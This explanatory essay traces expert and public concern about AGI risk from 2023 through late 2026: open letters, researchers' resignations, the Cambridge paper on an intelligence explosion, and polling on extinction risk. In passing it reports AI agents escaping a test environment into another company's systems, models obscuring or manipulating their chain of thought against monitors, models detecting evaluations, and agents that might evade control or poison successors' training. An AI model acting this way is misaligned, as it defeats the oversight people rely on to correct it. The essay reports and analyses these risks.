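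LeCun saw the same systems and told Rothman, "I'm not scared of A.I." He thought it would be relatively easy to give machines objectives that matched ours. He also called it a "simple fact" that people who are terrified of AGI are rarely the people who build AI models, according to jai's script for a video about the dispute. But by then Hinton and Bengio, who had built such models and shared the Turing Award with him, were warning about the dangers of AGI.

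In July 2023, Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that recent advances had led him, Hinton and LeCun to revise their estimates of when machines would reach broad human ability (*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023). Bengio was speaking for LeCun, who might have put it differently. If Bengio was right, the three men were surprised in the same direction but still disagreed about whether to be afraid.

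### What kind of evidence moved them?

Bengio changed his mind mainly because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were surprisingly capable. He had already read the argument for danger, and these systems gave him a reason to think it would apply within his lifetime. His later reading about safety persuaded him that nobody had a solution. Hinton was also surprised, and was persuaded in part by an argument, new to him, about how capable machines would become. He had already raised the problem of control in 2015, when he told Bostrom that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

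A change of view about timing alone can greatly change someone's estimate of the risk. Someone might think superhuman AI has a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years and, if it arrives, a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. They would then put the chance of a catastrophe from AI built in those twenty years at 1%. If seeing GPT-4 leads them to raise the chance of arrival to 90%, their estimate of catastrophe rises to 9%, even though they think superhuman AI is no more dangerous than before. Someone like LeCun, who thinks control will be fairly easy, might start with a 0.1% chance that superhuman AI would cause a catastrophe instead of 10%. The same change in timing would raise that person's overall estimate from 0.01% to 0.09%, which is still little reason to worry.

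The reversals are fairly good evidence that AI had advanced faster than its leading scientists expected, but weaker evidence that advanced AI would escape control. Though Hinton and Bengio know as much as anyone about how networks learn, nobody in 2023 had experience with machines more capable than people. Their surprise at AI's progress also shows that their earlier forecasts were poor, which is some reason to be cautious about their new ones.

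Still, their testimony is some evidence. Both men were admitting that they might have devoted their careers to something dangerous, which most people would be reluctant to do. Hinton also concluded that digital computers were better than brains while working on a project that would have benefited if brains were better.

### The pause letter

The letter Bengio signed came from the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2015 letter and the Asilomar principles. It appeared in late March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4. The institute opened the letter by quoting the Asilomar principles and complaining that the careful planning they recommend "is not happening", as reproduced in Stein-Perlman's *FLI open letter* (2023). It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", and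 governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly, according to GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023).

The proposed pause was narrower than many people assumed. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the institute did not want to stop AI research in general or withdraw existing products, and that only a handful of companies could train the models the pause covered. It suggested setting the limit by the amount of computation used in a training run. The institute's staff had written the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and others.

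The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* (2023) lists Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, co-founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, among the signatories. Some early names were fake because the letter leaked before the institute was ready to check them. Brown gives a total of more than 27,000 signatories in May, while Struckman and Kupiec's *Why They're Worried* (2023) gives over 50,000 at about the same time.

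Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed, and 37 replied. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect an apocalypse. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. The respondents had signed to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public, and their worries included misinformation, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. The sample is small, and the people who replied may not be typical, but the replies are a good reason not to count the letter's signatories as people who feared extinction.

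Hinton did fear human extinction from AI, but he refused to sign the letter calling for a six-month pause. "China's not going to stop developing it for six months," he told Rothman. He said people's first reaction to AI is that we have to stop it, just as their first reaction to cancer is that someone should cut it out. Two of his wives had died of cancer, and he thought it was important to recognise when cutting it out was a fantasy.

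No leading company announced a pause. Musk had incorporated a new AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter. But the letter attracted enormous publicity. One signatory, the neuroethicist Peter Reiner, thought it gave companies some cover for being cautious, though he admitted nobody could know whether they would otherwise have gone faster.

### The extinction statement

Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included Hinton, Bengio, the heads of the three companies, Russell, Ilya Sutskever and over 100 professors of AI. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired AAAI's sceptical panel of 2009, also signed,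 but LeCun did not.

Krueger, by then a professor at Cambridge, had proposed limiting the statement to one sentence. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said the aim was to unite experts who might disagree on the details, and described the statement as a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private (HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*). Because the sentence proposed no policy, Hinton and Bengio could both sign it even though they disagreed about the pause.

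The organisers of the 2015 letter had also won broad support by leaving things out, in their case any mention of extinction. The 2023 sentence was entirely about extinction, so nobody could sign it without publicly taking the risk seriously. It still committed people to very little, because it gave no probability, and someone who put the risk at 1% could reasonably agree that it deserved priority. Some critics suspected the executives of advertising how powerful their products were, or of seeking regulation that would burden smaller rivals. Professors with no company to promote were less likely to have those motives.

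### "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress"

In October 2023, shortly before the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, Hinton and Bengio posted a paper with colleagues on what they thought should be done. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) appeared in its final version in *Science* in May 2024. Its 25 authors included Russell, Krueger, Andrew Yao (China's first Turing Award winner), the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who died before the journal published it.

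They argued that AI could outperform people in many critical fields "within the current decade or the next", and that developers might accidentally give it the wrong goals because rewards rarely capture everything people want. Such a system might win people's trust, acquire money and copy itself to servers around the world. They also described a scenario much like Critch and Russell's, in which companies and armies that check AI's decisions lose to those that don't, and people gradually hand over control. They thought the result could include "the marginalization or extinction of humanity".

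Their main proposals were these:

- Companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. By one estimate they cite, only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety.
- Developers of the most powerful systems should have to show that their plans keep the risks acceptable, as makers of aircraft do, instead of leaving regulators to prove that a system is dangerous.
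- Governments should have expert agencies with much more money. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* compares the $10 million annual budget of the US AI Safety Institute with the $6.7 billion of the Food and Drug Administration.
- Governments should be ready to license exceptionally capable systems, limit their autonomy and halt their development if worrying abilities appear.
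- Strict rules should take effect automatically when AI reaches certain levels of ability, and relax if progress slows.

Bengio and colleagues called this a consensus paper, but the consensus was among 25 people who agreed to sign it, and they acknowledged in their summary that researchers disagree about how extreme risks would arise. They also didn't calculate the figure of one third, which seems to be a round number meaning "far more than now".

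Automatic rules, which take effect once an AI system reaches a set level of ability, are Bengio and colleagues' most promising answer to the disagreement about timing. LeCun, for example, could accept strict rules for machines that he doesn't expect to see soon, since the rules would hardly affect him if he turned out to be right. But it is hard to know when a system has reached that level. The researchers point out that tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't reliably show that it lacks one, so they wanted the limits set low enough to leave a wide margin for error. The rules would therefore start to restrict companies well before anyone could prove that there was a danger.

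## What have AI scientists and company staff said since 2024?

Since 2024, more of the warnings have come from people who were still building the systems that worried them. Hinton, by contrast, had left Google before he spoke freely, and Bengio had a university post.

### From the right to warn to a call for a ban

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Journalists then revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

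On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter on the right to warn about advanced AI, which Hinton, Bengio and Russell endorsed. They warned of dangers ranging from deeper inequality to loss of control of AI and human extinction. They said companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems but had little obligation to disclose it. They asked companies to drop agreements that barred staff from criticizing them over risks, to let staff report concerns anonymously to regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

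In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and strong public support for it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, but the heads of the leading companies did not. Unlike the 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause, the statement set no end date.

AI scientists and company staff disagreed widely about the risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, some experts think loss of control is implausible, some think it likely, and some think it fairly unlikely but serious enough to work on now. They disagree about whether future systems will be able to escape control, whether they will be inclined to, and whether people will give them the opportunity. The report had advisers from more than 30 countries and international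 organisations, which made it unlikely to favour one view.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril". The next big warning was *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement dated July 2026 and signed by 1,171 current employees of frontier AI companies. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken out of their test environment that summer and gained access to another company's systems.

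The statement argues roughly as follows:

1. The leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research.
2. AI could then improve faster than people can learn to understand or control it.
3. Society may therefore need the option of buying time.
4. Competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down alone.
5. Nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together.

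The signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to create those tools, so that the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not say what the tools should be. One example would be a way to check from outside whether a rival's data centre is training a new model.

Dario Amodei and four of Anthropic's other co-founders signed. So did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Leike, who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, also signed. Two years earlier, OpenAI staff had been afraid to put their names to a letter about whistleblowing.

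The statement does not contain the word "extinction", and the signatories' personal comments suggest several motives. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Laura Weidinger of Google wrote more cautiously that *if* AI would change the world as much as electricity, people should introduce it deliberately. An Anthropic employee thought American leadership mattered for "the liberties of the free world". The 1,171 signatories are a small part of the workforce of companies that include Google and Meta.

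### OpenAI's chief scientist asks for a slower pace

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay of 6 September, Pachocki (2026) went further than the July statement. He wrote that internal results gave him "a strong expectation" that progress could continue at its current speed until AI was improving itself. He thought no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

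His most specific reason for worry was technical. Current models reason in writing before they act, and OpenAI relies heavily on reading this *chain of thought*. The company tries not to reward or punish what a model writes there, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan. Pachocki reported that this method was becoming less reliable:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which puts indirect pressure on the reasoning too.
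- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Models can do more without writing anything down.

This is better evidence than a general statement of concern, because it names a safety method and explains why the method is failing. He hoped researchers could repair it, perhaps by also monitoring a network's internal activity directly.

Yet Pachocki also said that OpenAI was directing its research towards self-improving AI because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. On the same day, the company announced that its research organisation used 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (2026). He thought the strongest argument for going fast was that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend them against dangerous AI. He was right that defenders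 need good tools, but the same argument applies after every advance, because each stronger model gives defenders a reason to want another one.

### Coxon resigns and Hubinger agrees

Two days later, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

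According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Coxon criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. He said OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. Anthropic's staff, he said, understood the stakes well but believed that no rival would be as responsible as they were, so they had to get there first. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the safety work was inadequate under such pressure, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

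Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before he would have received any shares, though he still owned some in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he expected that it would have to. His resignation is therefore evidence about what people at Anthropic believe, not evidence of misconduct there. He said that senior people expressed more fear in private than they did to the press.

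Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed this the same night. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He thought the company was making an honest effort, but admitted that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his statement in full. Samuel Marks, another research leader there, added that the more senior employees were, the more they worried. This could be because people learn alarming things as they rise, or because Anthropic's most senior employees founded the company out of worry about AI.

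### Christiano joins OpenAI's board

On 9 September Paul Christiano joined the board and the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. He had led alignment research at the company until 2021 and co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". He had long been one of the more hopeful people among those who worry about AI, particularly compared with Yudkowsky.

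Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). He gave two main reasons. AI might soon automate AI research and improve very quickly. And companies train their agents to get as much reward as they can, which could teach them to evade human control and hide the evidence. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He was joining because he thought OpenAI could reduce it a good deal if it tried. Some people in the AI safety community criticised him for joining, since a director can't easily speak against his own company.

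Christiano put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Those figures imply that it rises to about 6% a year in the second and third years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collected several other estimates, which sound alike but describe different things:

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
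| Christiano | 15% | Catastrophic loss of control | Three years |
| Hinton | 10% to 20% | Human extinction | Not given |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not given |

Christiano thinks that most people, though not necessarily everyone, could die if humanity permanently lost control of superintelligence. Over a comparable period, he may be more worried than Hubinger about losing control but less worried about extinction. None of the four figures comes from a published calculation that others could check.

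### The slowdown and the lawsuit

Amodei replied to Coxon within days. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He also published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, had voiced similar alarm shortly before Coxon resigned. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also spoken in favour of being able to slow down.

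The heads of three rival companies said they could accept a slower pace if the others slowed down too. The next step was to discuss a slowdown with each other, but US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, even for a good cause. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies talk about safety, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

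On 18 September a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI company led by Elon Musk. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. The claim looks weak if it rests only on the public statements, because people can call for the same thing without agreeing to do it. But the suit gives each company's lawyers a reason to advise against the conversations that a coordinated slowdown would need.

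A company can still slow down on its own. According to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models by late September. A month earlier, it had started training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

### The Cambridge paper

Hinton and Bengio joined the month's argument with a technical paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy published on 28 September. Its 22 authors also include Pachocki, Jack Clark of Anthropic, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, the economist Anton Korinek and Andrew Barto, who shared a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. All wrote in a personal capacity.

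Eric Horvitz, another co-author, in 2009 chaired the AAAI panel that was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, though some of its members wanted researchers to define the term properly. Chan and colleagues define it as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less, but they admit in a note that it is still "tricky" to say exactly when one has begun.

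According to company data, AI wrote a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

The second figure matters more, because an AI system could write every line of code while people did all the thinking. If AI instantly did 26% of the work in a 100-day project and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would still take 74 days. If AI did 90%, it would take ten. The last tasks to be automated therefore matter most, and they are probably the hardest. Fortune (2026) reports that at OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed a person to step in at least once, and that researchers handed over very little high-level planning. Chan and colleagues add that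 OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete by how long they take a human expert. That length doubled about every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Chan and colleagues estimate that if the faster trend continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to do research projects that take a person several months.

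Suppose an AI system can now do a task that takes a person one eight-hour day. Mid-2028 is 21 months after the paper's publication, enough time for seven doublings at the faster rate. The system could then do tasks that take a person 1,024 hours, or about six months of full-time work. At the older rate, the task length would double only three times, to 64 hours, or eight working days. The forecast depends almost entirely on which trend holds, and the researchers call it tentative.

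#### Would progress speed up or fizzle out?

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on the unstated premise that the gains from each redesign would not shrink too fast. Chan and colleagues discuss attempts to measure this using *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, better software provides more and better researchers, but new ideas become harder to find. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the first effect is stronger, and gradually slows if *r* is below 1.

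The main study they cite, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At the average of these estimates, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. If each doubling instead took 16% longer than the last, the ninth alone would take nearly 15 months.

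The data do not rule out the slower case, because in two of the three areas the range of plausible values for *r* extends below 1. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains counted as software progress may have come from hardware.

Chips could also be a limit. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's existing computers could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's models. But researchers also need computers for their experiments. If those experiments must grow in step with the largest models, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. Large training runs can also take three months or more. Chan and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion is consistent with the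 evidence, that AI has not yet sped up research enough to start one, and that newer systems are probably getting close.

#### The risks and the recommendations

The first risk in the paper is that AI would advance faster than society could adapt. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and inject them one person at a time.

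The second risk is loss of control. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the skill to fix them. A misaligned system could also "poison" the training of its successors. Chan and colleagues write that, at the extreme, the result could be human extinction. The third risk is that one state, company or branch of government could get so far ahead that nobody could restrain it. This could happen even if the AI was perfectly obedient.

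They recommend that governments do three things:

- **Find out what is happening.** Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how quickly it is improving and how people supervise it. Governments could also place independent auditors inside companies, as they place inspectors in nuclear plants.
- **Develop ways to control the pace.** Governments could set safety conditions for further development, limit how much AI's abilities may grow in a given period, and prepare to pause particular work in data centres. Countries would need ways to check that others were keeping to any agreement.
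- **Prepare for the consequences.** This includes emergency plans, medical defences against engineered diseases, and safeguards against officials who might misuse AI.

The researchers do not call for an immediate pause, and they warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except its favourite. Their advice on reporting is the easiest to accept, because it would be useful whether *r* is high or low. Companies have most of the data needed to find out which it is.

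The paper is the most careful account so far of how an intelligence explosion might happen, but it offers much less explanation of why superhuman systems would turn against people. It mostly supports the claim that machines could soon become far more capable than people. A fast explosion would not by itself create mistakes about a system's goals, but it would make them harder to correct.

### What do insiders know that outsiders do not?

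Company staff see models months before the public does. They also see failed experiments, safety test results, and how much work the agents do. Pachocki based his forecast on "internal results" that he did not publish. Outsiders can't check such a claim at the time, but they can compare it with models released later.

Insiders also know how far their company's safety work has progressed. Hubinger is as well placed as anyone to say whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence, so his statement that it has none deserves a lot of weight. Coxon could report what his colleagues say in private, but after four months at the company he had probably heard only some of them. He said it was now an everyday experience to see models detect that people are testing them. This makes good test results less reassuring, as Bostrom had warned in 2014.

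But nobody at these companies has observed a superintelligence. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% depends partly on questions he has inside information about, such as how fast AI is improving, and partly on questions he has little more information about than the rest of us, such as whether a much more capable system would try to seize power. He has thought about the second kind for far longer than most people, which gives him expertise but not secret knowledge. Christiano had not worked at OpenAI for five years when he gave his estimate, and much of the evidence he cited was public, so an informed outsider can evidently reach similar conclusions.

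Some of the private information may soon become public. OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing to sell shares on the stock market, and Nolan points out that they will have to describe serious business risks in documents for investors. Companies have a legal reason to be truthful there, though they also tend to list every conceivable danger.

### October to December 2026

According to 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese news report on the Cambridge paper, Hinton wrote on 3 October that the idea of an intelligence explosion was old, but that many researchers at the frontier had only recently come to believe one might happen soon.

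The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" had addressed the US government, and its response was mixed. In October President Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force". In November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

By then the companies' leaders were also arguing about whether people should ever deliberately hand power to superintelligent AI. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand over power, and in many cases should. Altman and Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, argued for keeping humans in charge. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes.

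## How did public attention to AGI grow?

For decades, most people came across dangerous AI only in stories. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a spaceship's computer kills most of the crew after two of them discuss disconnecting it. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an American defence computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and takes over the world. In *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequel, a military network starts a nuclear war when its operators try to turn it off. Long before Omohundro's talk, screenwriters had evidently noticed that a machine with a job to do has a reason to stop people from switching it off. The films also gave the public an image of killer robots that researchers found easy to ridicule.

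People still bring up *The Terminator* when they talk about AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned it when a reporter asked him about AI in October 2026, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

Newspapers were much more cheerful about AI than films. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, who had chaired the AAAI panel, collected the paragraphs in the *New York Times* that mentioned AI from 1986 to 2016. They paid online workers to rate the mood of each paragraph and label its hopes and fears. Coverage grew sharply after 2009 and was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout, but worry about losing control of AI became more common in the later years. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study of British news by Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen,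 found that nearly 60% of articles about AI were about companies' products and announcements.

### Hawking and Musk in 2014

Two celebrities brought the fear of extinction into the news. In August 2014 Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he told an audience at MIT that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". In December a BBC reporter asked the physicist Stephen Hawking about the new software that helped him speak. Hawking answered that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", because it could redesign itself faster and faster while humans evolved slowly. This was Good's argument. Neither man was an AI researcher or added much to the argument, but newspapers around the world repeated their words.

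The following spring, 44% of Americans were at least somewhat worried that AI might threaten humanity's existence, according to Monmouth University Poll's *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Only 12% had heard a lot about recent developments in AI, and they were about as likely to worry as people who had heard nothing, so news coverage probably wasn't the main cause. Worry was more common among people with no education beyond high school (54%) than among college graduates (28%).

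### ChatGPT and the Bletchley summit

ChatGPT gave the public an AI they could try themselves, and one bank estimated that it had 100 million users within about two months of its release. Google searches for "AI" also rose steeply from the end of 2022, but some people searching may only have wanted help with a task such as writing an essay, so the searches are better evidence of curiosity than of fear.

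In late January 2023, Monmouth University Poll (2023) repeated its 2015 question and found that the share of people who were worried had risen from 44% to 55%. The margin of error was almost six points, so the true rise could have been quite a bit smaller. The rise came before leading scientists spoke up through the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement.

In May 2023, the extinction statement put the word "extinction" into headlines around the world. Politicians were also paying attention, and like the public, they sometimes got their ideas from popular culture. An aide told the Associated Press that President Biden had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain.

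In November 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it did not mention extinction. A few days before the summit, Sunak had said that humanity might lose control of AI in the most extreme cases, but that people needn't lose sleep over it yet. The summit led to the *International AI Safety Report*.

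### A lull and a bestseller

Public worry didn't keep growing after 2023. YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will end the human race. In April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 43% less than three weeks after the Bletchley summit (YouGov, 2023), and 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. It was 37% in March 2025, but YouGov (2025) found that it was back to 43% by June.

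The dip probably came about because people had got used to chatbots and nothing terrible had happened. Governments also gave less attention to AI safety. The organisers of the Paris summit in February 2025 dropped "safety" from its name, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety.

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that building a superintelligence would kill everyone, because companies grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, so nobody can choose what a superintelligence will want. They call for an international halt. Unlike Bostrom's bestseller, the book was written for a general audience. It reached the *New York Times* bestseller list, which shows that many people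 wanted it that week but not how many read it or agreed with it.

### September 2026

Jacob Coxon's posts about his resignation from Anthropic drew over 110 million views on X, by Axios' count. X counts a view each time a post appears on someone's screen, including repeat views by the same person, so the number of readers was probably much smaller. The posts still took the argument well beyond technology news. Nine days after Coxon resigned, a San Diego television station carried *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, in which Brown (2026) told viewers that AI could kill the entire human species.

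Journalists now had to explain p(doom) to people who had never heard of it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* listed estimates as high as 99.99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It also quoted Hinton, who had told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Another Axios story compared a 10% p(doom) to a head of safety at Boeing announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of catastrophe. An engineer would base that figure on tests and crash records, which p(doom) lacks, but passengers would hardly be less worried if the engineer were guessing.

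### What the polls found

Several polls followed within weeks. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported one for *Politico*, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported another. In November, Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compared five surveys for the website Our World in Data. The table lists these with a 2026 survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos and some earlier polls, including one from October 2025 that Android Central described.

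| Date | Pollster | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2015 | Monmouth University Poll | 1,005 US adults | Worried that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race" | 44% |
| January 2023 | Monmouth University Poll | 805 US adults | The same | 55% |
| April 2023 | YouGov | 1,000 US citizens | Concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% |
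| October 2025 | YouGov for Yahoo | 1,770 US adults | Likely that AI will improve but "never surpass human intelligence" | 61% |
| September 2026 | Public First for *Politico* | 2,064 US adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
| September 2026 | CBS News | US adults | Worried that AI models "will act on their own to harm people" | Most |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University | US adults | Concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |
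| October 2026 | AP-NORC | US adults | Speed of AI's development | 64% "too fast" |
| November 2026 | Our World in Data | Five surveys, 1,320 to 3,488 US adults each | General views of AI | More negative than positive in all five |
| 2026 | Ipsos | 32 countries | Excited or nervous about AI | Asia and Latin America more excited, Europe and North America more nervous |

The Monmouth and Quinnipiac polls come closest to a long record. The share of Americans who were "very" worried or concerned rose from 16% in 2015 to 25% in early 2023 and 38% in September 2026. Part of the last increase may come from the change in wording, since it is easier to be "concerned" about what could "potentially" happen than to be "worried" about it. But wording can't easily explain the whole rise from 16% to 38%.

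Roser left out polls of people who had signed up to answer surveys online, including YouGov's. Such polls can be badly wrong. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3% when it put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. YouGov's figures can still show change, because any bias in its panel should be about the same from year to year.

Democrats and Republicans have also diverged in their concern about AI. In August 2023, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could someday threaten humanity's existence, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023). By September 2026, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). These questions differ, but responses to a question YouGov repeated show the same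 split, as concern rose among liberals and stayed flat among conservatives.

### How wording changes the answer

In August 2023, three quarters of Americans agreed that AI *could* someday threaten humanity's existence, but three months later only 43% were concerned that it *would* end the human race. Someone can consistently give both answers, just as few people worry about asteroids even though one could kill us all.

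Even "concerned" is ambiguous. Two people might both put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand, yet one might be very concerned because the outcome would be so terrible, while the other might call it too unlikely to bother with. So the 73% in Quinnipiac's poll doesn't mean that this many Americans expect a disaster, or even think one fairly likely.

In April 2023 YouGov checked whether its questions had frightened people. Its first poll had asked about machines overtaking human intelligence and mentioned "profound risks to society" before it asked about extinction. A second poll removed these prompts and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible. Both polls gave the same result, 46%.

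That second poll also asked about eight other ways humanity might end. AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (both 66%), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would wipe us out, which suggests that some people will say they are concerned about almost anything a pollster names. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race without naming a cause, only 43% were concerned, fewer than for nuclear weapons alone. Those answers are inconsistent, since nuclear war is one of the ways humanity could end, but a specific threat is easier to picture.

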